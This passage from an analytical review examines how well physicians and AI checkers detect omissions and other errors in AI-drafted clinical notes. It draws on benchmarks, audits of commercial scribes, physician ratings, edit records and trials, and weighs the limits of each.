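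These percentages measure accuracy across all the texts, including those without errors, so they can't be compared directly with the catch rates for patient messages. A physician who sent all 18 of Biro's drafts unread would have been 78% accurate, because 14 had no errors, but would have caught none of the errors in the other four. A fairer comparison uses only the texts that contained errors. For the four most common types of error, the MEDEC doctors found the faulty sentence 60% to 76% of the time, about twice the catch rate for patient messages.

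Several differences could account for the gap. The MEDEC doctors knew that they were looking for errors and did not have to reply to a patient, and the errors were far more common and of different kinds. Two doctors are also too few to generalize from. They outperformed every model in the paper at judging whether a text contained an error, but those models date from 2024, so that comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

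The MEDEC task also differs from reviewing a note of one's own consultation. The MEDEC doctors had never met the patients and had no transcript, so they could only judge whether a text made medical sense. Each error in the hospital notes had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so the text itself contained evidence of the error. In the chest pain case, a note could record a sore breastbone, diagnose muscle strain and omit the patient's remark about his father without contradicting itself. A MEDEC reviewer would have no reason to object to that note, but the doctor who saw the patient might remember the remark.

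The opposite can also happen. A doctor who wrongly believes that the pain is muscular will find that the note matches her memory. A reviewer new to the case, with no diagnosis to defend, might notice that the recorded findings don't support that diagnosis.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target among other items on a screen. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

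Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff, and notes that it has proved hard to reduce.

One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a shift in criterion, the level of evidence at which a searcher says "yes". With a stricter criterion, a searcher dismisses more of what she sees, even though she may see as well as before.

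A simple model shows how large the shift can be. Suppose each draft gives a physician some degree of suspicion, which averages 0 for sound drafts and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She investigates a draft when her suspicion passes a threshold. If *p* is the share of faulty drafts, and missing an error is *k* times as bad as investigating a sound draft, her best threshold is

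1 + ½ × ln[(1 − *p*) / (*k* × *p*)].

The table gives the share of errors she would miss at that threshold. All the inputs are invented except the 22%, which comes from Biro's study (4 of 18 drafts).

| Share of drafts with an error | Errors missed if both mistakes are equally bad | Errors missed if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 22% | 35% | 6% |
| 5% | 68% | 25% |
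| 1% | 90% | 56% |

This physician is equally good at telling sound drafts from faulty ones in every row, and she isn't biased. She misses more errors because stopping to investigate is less likely to turn one up. Wolfe's searchers changed much less than the model predicts when mistakes are equally bad, so the numbers shouldn't be read as a forecast. But they show that a rising miss rate can come from a sensible response to reliable drafts.

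Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A physician reading her fifteenth routine message could miss an error for the same reason, whether an AI or a person wrote the draft.

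If serious errors are much rarer in practice than in Biro's simulation, physicians at work may catch fewer than a third of them. This extrapolates from people searching pictures to doctors reading prose, and none of these studies tested it directly. The 20 physicians also saw only 18 drafts, which gave them little chance to learn how common errors were.

Fewer errors can reach patients even when physicians catch a smaller share of them. In the model's middle column, when 22% of drafts are faulty, the physician catches about 14 errors per 100 drafts and misses about 8. When 1% are faulty, she catches 0.1 and misses 0.9. As drafts improve, safety therefore depends more on the software and less on the physician's review.

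How rare errors are also depends on which errors are counted. A physician may correct clumsy phrases in most of her drafts but see a dangerous mistake only once a month. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people who looked for several targets at once found common targets more reliably than rare ones. If reading drafts works the same way, making frequent small corrections won't keep a physician alert to rare, dangerous errors. The physicians who edited a faulty reply but left the fault in place may be an example.

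Researchers use so many faulty drafts to limit how many each physician has to review. If one draft in 100 contained an error, each physician would have to review about 400 drafts to encounter four with errors.

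## Whether missing information is harder to notice than wrong information

A draft note about the man with chest pain could say that his father had a heart attack at 76 instead of 46, or it could leave the father out. Either error makes angina look less likely than it should. Intuitively, the doctor would probably notice the wrong age more easily than the missing father, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) raises the same possibility about clinicians who review AI drafts. There are good arguments for this, and strong evidence that AI checkers find missing information harder to notice than wrong information, but the evidence on clinicians is much more limited.

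### The argument for omission blindness

The first part of the argument is that an omission gives the doctor nothing to check against her memory. If the note contains "76", she can compare that number with what she remembers, and people usually find it easier to recognise something than to recall it without a prompt. If the note leaves out the father, she has to think of him unprompted, decide that he belongs there, and then see that he is missing. The generation effect, described earlier, would make this harder because she didn't write the note.

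Wrong information isn't always easier to notice than missing information. A doctor who reads "denies breathlessness" in a draft note may come to believe she asked about breathing when she didn't, because she asks most patients with chest pain about it. To catch the error, she would have to remember that she didn't ask, which may be as hard as remembering a detail the note left out.

Editing a draft also changes the doctor's task. A doctor who writes a note herself has to ask what matters about the patient, but when she edits a fluent draft, she may ask only whether each sentence is right. She then accepts the draft's selection of facts instead of making her own. The closest evidence is Fischhoff's finding that people overlook causes missing from a diagram. A diagram of causes differs from a clinical note, but both look complete to the reader.

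Psychologists also describe a more general tendency called the feature-positive effect, in which people and animals learn more readily from the presence of a feature than from its absence. For example, a pigeon learns faster when a mark signals food than when the mark's absence does. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, explains this by error-driven learning, in which an animal learns from the gap between what it expected and what it got. The pigeon quickly links the mark with food when the mark appears on every rewarded trial, but when its absence signals food, the pigeon has to learn about each background separately, which takes longer.

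The pigeon findings are weak support for omission blindness in doctors. The pigeons were learning a rule over many rewarded trials, while a doctor already knows that family history matters and has to apply that knowledge to one note. The need for feedback is most likely to carry over to doctors. A doctor who signs a note that leaves out the father may never find out, so she has little chance to learn from the mistake.

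Layout could also affect how easily a doctor notices an omission. If the draft has a "Family history" heading with nothing under it, the doctor can see the gap without remembering what the patient said about relatives. If the draft has no such heading, nothing on the screen shows that the information is missing.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

The benchmark that Fox and colleagues released in August 2026 tests AI checkers, not people. These checkers are language models that read the transcript of a consultation and the note, then report problems. Companies use them because clinicians can't review as many notes as AI scribes produce.

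To measure whether a checker finds omissions, researchers need to know exactly what each note is missing. Fox and colleagues first looked at two public collections of consultations with notes by clinicians. All 98 of the notes they audited differed materially from their own transcripts, with an average of 7 to 11 discrepancies per note, so the team couldn't use them as a correct reference. They used language models to extract the facts from each transcript, audit them, and repair the note until it matched. They then made a faulty copy of each repaired note by removing, adding or altering one fact.

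About a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the team's checks. The finished set has 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with a commission. The main results use 495 of them. The consultations were simulated or scripted and involved no real patients.

The main measure compares the scores a checker gives to paired notes. Suppose the clean note records the father's heart attack and the faulty note is identical except that it doesn't mention him. The checker scores each note from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. The pair counts as 1 if the clean note scores higher, a half if the scores are equal, and 0 if the faulty note scores higher. The average over all pairs is 1 for a perfect checker and 0.5 for one that guesses or gives every note the same score.

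Fox and colleagues tested eight checker designs, all using the same model. The designs differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the model gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether the team asked it once or eight times. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Ties explain much of the poor result on omissions. One design ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and, in another 63%, gave the note with a fact removed the same score as the original. Each tie counts as half, so the design scored 0.585 (0.27 plus half of 0.63).

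A hospital would do worse than these figures suggest, because it has no correct version of a note to check it against. The best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Another flagged 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of sound ones.

The gap between commissions and omissions also appeared when the team ran two of the designs on a model from a different company. Other studies mostly found the same pattern. Fox and colleagues cite Dahlberg and colleagues' finding that a clinical checker responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. However, Hussain and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a study of mental health chatbots that used a different measure.

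Fox and colleagues' explanation for the gap is similar to the argument about doctors. A model can examine the text of a wrong statement, but an omission leaves it no text to examine. They draw on AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which language models had both the original document and the edited one. The models found insertions easily but did far worse on deletions, and improved when the researchers marked where they had removed text. The suggested cause is that the models attend to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves none to attend to. This explanation is specific to language models, so applying the result to clinicians would require separate evidence.

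### Checking a list of facts

Rewording the instructions, asking several times, and letting software search for better prompts all failed to produce a usable omission checker at the standard settings. What helped was to replace the open question with many small ones. The team's own system does this in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts (about 39 per consultation).
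2. Another model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
3. A third model looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For the man with chest pain, the list would include "father had a heart attack at 46". The model can then check the note for that specific fact instead of searching for unspecified omissions.

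The last step matters because an average would hide the omission. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts present by less than three percentage points, and that share varies by more than that among sound notes. Fox and colleagues chose the rule in step 4 after seeing some of their results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. But the rule did slightly better on the 162 omission pairs not used to choose it than on the whole set.

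The automated search for better prompts produced a second method, a prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check each one in a single call. At the standard settings, it flagged 23% of notes with an omission and 22% of sound ones, which made it useless for telling them apart. It worked once the team let the model reason at length before answering.

| Checker | Score on commission pairs | Score on omission pairs | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
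|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four-step system | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The four-step system is poor at detecting errors of commission because an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital using it would need another checker for wrong statements. But each of its flags identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score below 10 and the reader has to find out why.

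Both methods still miss most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the four-step system would flag about 25 of them, along with 24 of the 900 notes without one. The single prompt would flag about 37, along with 56 of the 900. Both do better on omissions graded critical, with the four-step system flagging 40% and the single prompt 59%.

The four-step system's success is somewhat circular, since the team built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts and then tested a system that does the same. Fox and colleagues answer that a cruder fact-listing method with its own prompts scored just as well on omission pairs. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one set of prompts, but every omission in the benchmark still comes from a list that a model extracted. No outside clinicians have confirmed that they would want these omissions corrected.

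### When the fact survives elsewhere

Neither method can detect an omission from one section when the fact appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose the family history section leaves out the father, but the plan says "heart tracing today, as father had heart attack at 46". A checker that searches the whole note for the father will find him in the plan and miss the omission. The four-step system flagged none of the 57 notes of this type, and the single prompt flagged four, about the same rate as for sound notes.

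The checkers are arguably right, because the information is still there. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a colleague who reads only the family history would miss it. That is a real fault, but it is closer to misfiling than to omission. Excluding these notes raises the detection rates from 24.6% to about 31% for the four-step system and from 36.9% to about 44% for the single prompt.

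The team also ran both methods on 261 notes that three commercial scribes had written from the same kinds of simulated consultation. Detection rose to 52% for the four-step system, which also flagged 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no fault. For the single prompt, the figures were 85% and 44%. Real drafts leave out more than the benchmark's notes do, so some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the auditors missed or considered too minor to count. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a known omission and 5% of the others. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using its own notes.

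### Do clinicians have the same weakness?

Fox and colleagues think missing information is not harder to notice than wrong information. They base this on the patient-message study, where the catch rates for the two types of error were similar, but they call the comparison only indicative. The study was so small that its result is compatible with a true gap of 20 percentage points in either direction, even if we treat every review as independent.

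In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the simulated consultations and hospital records they were based on, and highlighted any important sentence that the summary had left out. In 38 reviews without help from software, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average. Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the average is weak evidence of how a typical clinician would do. All three were co-authors of the paper.

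These clinicians had the source beside them and knew they were looking for omissions. A doctor who checks a note from memory has neither advantage, so Fox and colleagues treat 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound. Poor recall can't be the whole reason people miss omissions, because these clinicians missed half of them without having to remember anything.

Some of those misses may have been disagreements, however. A language model, GPT-5, decided which omissions counted, and only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on its list. Clinicians also disagree with each other. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians judged possible omissions from AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.8. A study that only counts corrections would record a miss even when a doctor noticed a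 missing fact and left it out because she thought it trivial.

The clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues also removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences when they worked without help. This is close to the 50.4% figure, but the similarity does not show that people are equally good at both tasks, because the 47% is based on edits rather than highlights. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, which would remove unsupported sentences whether or not anyone had noticed they were wrong.

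Radiologists have done somewhat better. Fox and colleagues quote a study by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, in which twelve readers caught between 42% and 92% of omissions, with an average of 61.8%. These omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself, such as a word needed to complete a sentence. Nothing in the note would show that the father's heart attack was missing. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes another test, by Gertz and colleagues, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of planted errors and other readers caught 80.0%. Those figures combine omissions with insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, so they can't show which type was hardest to catch.

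The figures don't show whether physicians or AI checkers are better at noticing omissions. The best AI checkers caught 25% to 37% of omissions, and the physicians in the message study caught a similar share, but the physicians were answering messages while the checkers were comparing notes with transcripts. A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, as Fox and colleagues insist, and they give none for the physicians.

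Clinicians clearly miss many omissions, but it is unproven whether they miss them more often than equally important incorrect statements, because no study here planted matched errors of both types in notes of the reviewers' own consultations.

### A fairer test

Researchers could run that experiment with an actor playing the patient. Every doctor would see the same actor follow the same script, which would mention that the patient's father had a heart attack at 46. The researchers would write an accurate note of each visit, then randomly choose whether the doctor's draft kept the father's heart attack, omitted it everywhere, or gave his age at the time as 76. Because both errors would involve the same fact, a difference in how often doctors caught them couldn't come from one fact being more important than the other.

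The doctors would then review their drafts at different times, some straight after the visit, some at the end of the clinic and some the next day. If doctors miss omissions because they forget details of the visit, the catch rate for omissions should fall faster with time than the rate for commissions. Giving some doctors the transcript should then close much of the gap between the two rates. Another group could write down the facts that mattered before opening the draft. If that helped them catch omissions even without a delay, it would suggest that a fluent draft normally displaces the doctor's own list of those facts.

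The results would be easier to interpret if the researchers also counted how often doctors "correct" statements that were right, since someone who rewrites everything will catch more errors by accident. They should also ask each doctor, after the review, whether the father's heart attack belonged in the note. A doctor who says yes but signed the note without it has shown omission blindness, while one who says no has made a clinical judgement that others may dispute.

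The experiment would need to be much larger than the patient-message study. If doctors caught 50% of commissions and 30% of omissions, researchers would need about 90 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 40% and 30%, they would need about 350 of each. These numbers apply only if every review is independent. They would be higher if each doctor reviewed several notes.

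## Audits, edit records and clinicians' accounts from systems in use

Except in experiments with planted errors, researchers who study AI scribes usually count either the errors in the drafts or the edits clinicians make. Biased review affects how many errors remain in the signed notes, which is harder to measure than either.

Suppose the draft for the man with chest pain contains four errors, and his doctor makes ten changes. Seven tidy the wording, two correct errors, and one adds "denies breathlessness", although she never asked about it. The signed note has three errors, two left from the draft and one she added. Someone who audits the draft would count four errors, and the edit log would show ten changes. A researcher could find the three errors in the signed note only by comparing it with a recording of the visit. Comparing both with the draft would show which errors the doctor missed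 and which she introduced.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The team that built the omission benchmark also audited notes from three commercial scribes in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They ran the same 142 consultations through all three products in June and August 2026. The team works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, but they say they used none of the company's products in the measurements. The consultations were recordings with actors as patients, simulated US visits, and scenarios the team wrote. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565. No clinician edited or signed any of the notes.

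The counting had three stages:

1. A language model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies compared each remaining candidate with the transcript and the note. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements.

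The panel kept 618 candidate errors. Many were duplicates, and the team estimates that they represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval, 27.0% to 35.6%).

Some of these errors would be serious for a patient with chest pain. In one consultation about chest pain, the recording missed the patient's answer to a question about allergies, and the note stated that the patient was allergic to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another consultation, the note recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the clinician still had to arrange it. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

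The products had no access to a patient record, which somewhat inflates the share of notes with an error. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the hospital's records would already have the name. Without the invented identities and dates, the error rate falls to 24.8%. The rate also varied from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on where the consultations came from, so a different mix would have given a different overall rate.

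A doctor would presumably notice if a note recorded an examination she couldn't have done over the phone. A false aspirin allergy might be harder to spot, because she did ask about allergies. Fox and colleagues didn't test which errors clinicians would catch, and they describe such a test as the obvious next step.

### The same candidates under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on how they counted errors. They had one of the reviewing models reassess 1,295 candidate errors from a sample of 115 notes, with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction. The model was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

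The share of candidates the model kept rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The table compares these two results with those of the other strict reviewer and the full panel.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates kept | Notes with an error | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
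| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Reviewers found errors in between 28% and 97% of the same notes, depending on the reviewer and the instruction. Even with the same strict instruction, one model flagged about twice as many notes as the other. An error rate therefore means little without a definition of what counted as an error.

Comparisons between products also depend on the standard. Under the strict panel, the share of candidates kept was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and the two worst products changed places.

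A review by two clinicians doesn't settle which standard is right. A physician author and an independent clinician reviewed separate samples without knowing the panel's decisions. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors the panel had kept and all 13 of the candidates it had rejected, which suggests that their standard was closer to the lenient one. However, the panel had rated all 13 as important before rejecting them, so they aren't typical of its rejections. The clinicians also accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and people who are asked to confirm flagged errors may tend to agree.

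Clinicians don't agree closely with each other about which documentation errors are genuine. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged flagged errors, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why omissions dominate some audits

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in the census. Fox and colleagues compare this with three earlier audits in which people judged the notes. Biro and colleagues found that omissions were 83% of one commercial scribe's errors and 54% of another's. Omissions were 76.3% of the errors in Anderson and colleagues' audit of five platforms, and 86.3% when Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

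The table shows that the strict instruction can't explain most of the gap between the census's low share of omissions and the 54% figure. The lenient instruction multiplied the number of errors by more than eight but raised the share of omissions by only about six percentage points. Omissions were only 31% of the candidates in that sample, so a reviewer who accepted every candidate would still have reported a share far below 54%.

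The panel's uneven strictness explains more. It kept 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check a transcript for the word "aspirin" but has to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. If the panel had also kept 24.6% of the omission candidates, it would have kept about 315 instead of 78, and omissions would have been roughly 44% of its total.

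Like the AI checkers described earlier, the panel rejected some reported omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections the team examined. An auditor who checks each section separately might have counted these as omissions.

The remaining gap probably comes partly from how people searched. Kernberg and colleagues scored notes against a list of facts that each note should contain, and Anderson and colleagues also used a rubric for each case. A reviewer with such a list will find missing facts easily but may pay less attention to an invented detail that isn't on it. Eleven of the census's 12 searches looked either for errors in general or for something other than omissions. Products also differ, since the same reviewers found the 83% for one product and the 54% for another.

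These audits show that omissions are common and that a method designed to detect them will find more, but they can't establish what share of a scribe's errors are omissions.

### Physicians who rated their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, in which 31 volunteers produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The physicians who had seen the patients rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

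| Problem the physician reported | Drafts affected | Drafts where it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination (content that nobody discussed) | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information included by mistake or misattributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious problem, meaning one rated 4 or 5 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5. One draft incorrectly recorded that the patient had diabetes. Another left out weight loss and fatigue that the patient had described.

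The physicians had an advantage over outside auditors because they knew what had happened in the room, including anything nobody said aloud. But a physician's rating depends on the same memory and assumptions as her review. If she has forgotten that the patient mentioned his father, she won't add that detail to the note or report the omission in the survey. Her rating would make both the draft and her review look better than they were.

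The survey's wording adds to this problem because it asked whether the draft left out information "that you would have included" when writing the note without AI. A doctor already convinced that the pain was muscular might not have included the father, so by this definition nothing is missing. Confirmation bias could therefore lower the reported error rate as well as the quality of the signed note.

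Clinicians may miss many errors when they judge AI notes. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint from a scribe vendor in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the difference may come from false alarms or a stricter standard, so the clinicians didn't necessarily miss three quarters of the errors.

In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, which is close to the 18% at UC Davis. Fox and colleagues describe the two figures as consistent but don't treat the similarity as validation. Even consistency may be too strong a claim, because the two groups studied different notes with different methods, and a more lenient panel would have produced a higher census figure.

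### How much clinicians edit

UC Davis also obtained edit data from the vendor for 960 of the pilot's notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited. They changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

It's tempting to treat the 14.9% as the share of notes that nobody checked, but a physician can read a draft carefully and find nothing to change. Physicians reported no concerns at all about 68% of the drafts they rated, which is far more than the share they left alone. The ratings and the edit data cover different sets of notes, but if the two sets were similar, physicians edited at least 53% of all drafts even though they would have reported no error in them. (About 85% of drafts had edits, and only 32% had a reported concern.)

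The unedited notes could all have been sound, or many could have contained errors. Taylor and colleagues are studying how the vendor's edit data relate to physicians' ratings, which may help settle this.

The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. In a 250-word note, correcting the recorded age of a patient's father from 76 to 46 changes 0.4% of the words but could affect the patient's care. Deleting 50 words about carrying boxes up to the loft removes 20% and may make no difference to that care. A doctor could have a high edit rate because she is vigilant, dislikes the scribe's style, or receives bad drafts.

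### Why clinicians say they edit

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge's AI scribe in outpatient care. In January and February 2026, the researchers showed them examples of edits and asked why they made changes in their own work.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
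|---|---|
| To make the note read professionally and quicker to review | 26 of 30 |
| To make it complete and precise enough for the specialty | 25 of 30 |
| To meet billing, legal and evidence requirements | 25 of 30 |
| To correct inaccuracies | 17 of 30 |

These numbers don't show how many edits each reason caused, and the examples may have prompted some of the answers. But they fit the UC Davis data, in which physicians apparently edited many drafts they considered error-free.

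Clinicians notice some omissions. Several said they added the patient's denials of symptoms, which the scribe had left out. Others restored missing screening questions or details of the risks they had discussed with the patient. Many of these are items that clinicians expect in every note of a certain type or that insurers require, so a clinician can notice that one is missing without remembering much about the visit. She may be less likely to notice the omission of a remark the patient made while buttoning his shirt, because she doesn't routinely expect one. The interviews can't test this, since clinicians can describe only the omissions they noticed.

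The clinicians also corrected text that was too certain. One complained that a diagnosis described as possible came out as definitive, the same fault as in the chest pain draft that turned "could be muscular" into "musculoskeletal chest pain". A doctor might make such an edit because she is keeping an open mind about the diagnosis, or out of legal caution. One clinician preferred "low suspicion for lupus" to "it's not lupus" as protection in case the diagnosis was wrong. Since both motives can produce the same edit, an edit log can't show whether a doctor who adds "likely" has reconsidered her diagnosis.

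Guo and colleagues recruited mainly from clinicians who had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, and 30 of the 99 they invited took part. Clinicians who had stopped using the tool may well have described it differently.

In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) evaluated a National Health Service pilot that ran in the English Midlands from May to September 2025. They interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, secretaries, managers and vendors, and observed 16 hours of consultations. Some primary care staff stopped using the scribe before the study ended because its text was inaccurate, its functions were limited and its templates were hard to change.

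Clinicians in the pilot added medication doses and relevant history that the summaries had missed, and they cut details that didn't matter. One general practitioner said that reading what had happened at the last consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for their own brief notes. Long summaries could plausibly make review worse, since a clinician with ten minutes per patient can't spend half of them reading. Cresswell and colleagues didn't measure how many errors remained.

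A few users also said that the summaries didn't remind them of the consultation the way their own notes did. This matches AHRQ's concern that clinicians remember less when they leave the writing to a scribe. But nobody tested what these clinicians could recall, and one hospital clinician quoted by Cresswell and colleagues was only wondering whether an AI-written letter would trigger the memory, not reporting that it had failed to.

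Some clinicians changed how they spoke so that the scribe would record their reasoning. One described talking as if there were "a ghost in the room". If a doctor says "your father's heart attack at 46 makes me want a heart tracing", the scribe is more likely to include the heart attack in the note, and she may be more likely to remember it. Speaking this way prevents an error before the draft is written, so the benefit would not show up in her edits or in the share of draft errors that reviewers catch.

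### Hospital summaries edited in three minutes

A study at NYU Langone Health in New York comes closer to measuring the errors left after review, though it took place outside live care. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 100 patients who had been in hospital in December 2023. Each patient had two summaries, one written by clinicians and one drafted by OpenAI models inside the hospital's record system.

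Ten residents edited the summaries without knowing whether a clinician or a model had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary. Eight attending physicians, who are senior to residents, then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing the source.

Residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' drafts. The AI drafts were longer, which explains part of the gap. The difference in total characters changed was not statistically significant.

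The attending physicians considered the edited AI summaries more complete than the clinician-written ones. They saw no difference in accuracy in 129 of 200 comparisons. They judged the clinician-written version freer of false statements in 52 comparisons and the AI version freer in 19. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 that favored the clinician-written version.

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that attending physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-originated drafts. The attendings rated versions that residents had already edited, so false statements remained after the residents' review.

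Small and colleagues don't report how many errors the drafts had before editing, so their results fit two explanations equally well: residents reviewed the AI drafts less carefully, or the AI drafts had more errors to begin with. In an invented example, an AI draft starts with ten errors and a resident removes six, while a clinician's draft starts with five and the resident removes two. The edited AI draft has four errors and the edited clinician's draft has three, even though the resident caught 60% of the AI's errors and only 40% of the clinician's.

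Small and colleagues list automation bias among several possible causes. Automation bias in its usual sense is a weak explanation here because the residents didn't know which drafts AI had written, though some may have recognised its style. A fluent and apparently complete summary could also discourage checking, whoever wrote it.

The models of the time couldn't take in a whole hospital record, so the tool summarised summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues say newer models no longer need this workaround. They also acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short and may have let more errors through. According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians will get the tool.

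### An intake chatbot that left no visible trace

The best evidence against widespread copying comes from a randomized trial in China, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to see a specialist with or without using a chatbot first. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with a history, up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report just before the consultation.

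Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists then adopted the chatbot's assessments. They trained software to distinguish 576 notes about patients who had used the chatbot from 300 about patients who hadn't, and it did no better than chance (*p* = 0.81). The groups also showed no significant difference in their histories and examinations, or in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

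That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone specifically to prevent copying into the notes, so we can't infer from the result what happens when a draft is already in the record and the doctor only has to sign it.

The test could also miss a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion in her own words. Suppose the chatbot suggests muscle strain for the man with chest pain, and the specialist writes "muscle strain" instead of "angina". Her note would look like any other note about muscle strain, and it would still contain one diagnosis. If the chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases and specialists follow it in half of those, about 29 of the 576 notes would contain a wrong diagnosis because of the chatbot. Software that looks for a general difference between two groups of notes could easily miss them.

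Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence the specialists. Of the 111 who took part, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses as one of the chatbot's most valuable features. In a separate comparison, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with the report in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the remaining cases, the specialist had left that part of the note blank, so the diagnoses that specialists recorded matched the report at least 92% of the time.

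High agreement doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the specialists. It may usually have been right, and they might have reached the same diagnoses without it. Control patients never used the chatbot, so there were no reports to compare with their notes. If they had used it and the specialists hadn't been shown the reports, the researchers could have measured how often specialists agreed with advice they hadn't read, as the Madrid trial of a diagnostic assistant did.

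### How many omissions reach the signed note?

If 18% of drafts have an omission, as at UC Davis, and reviewers catch a quarter to a third of them, as in the patient-message simulation, then roughly 12% (18% × 2/3) to 13.5% (18% × 3/4) of signed notes would still have one. In a pilot of 7,545 notes, that would be about 900 to 1,000 notes.

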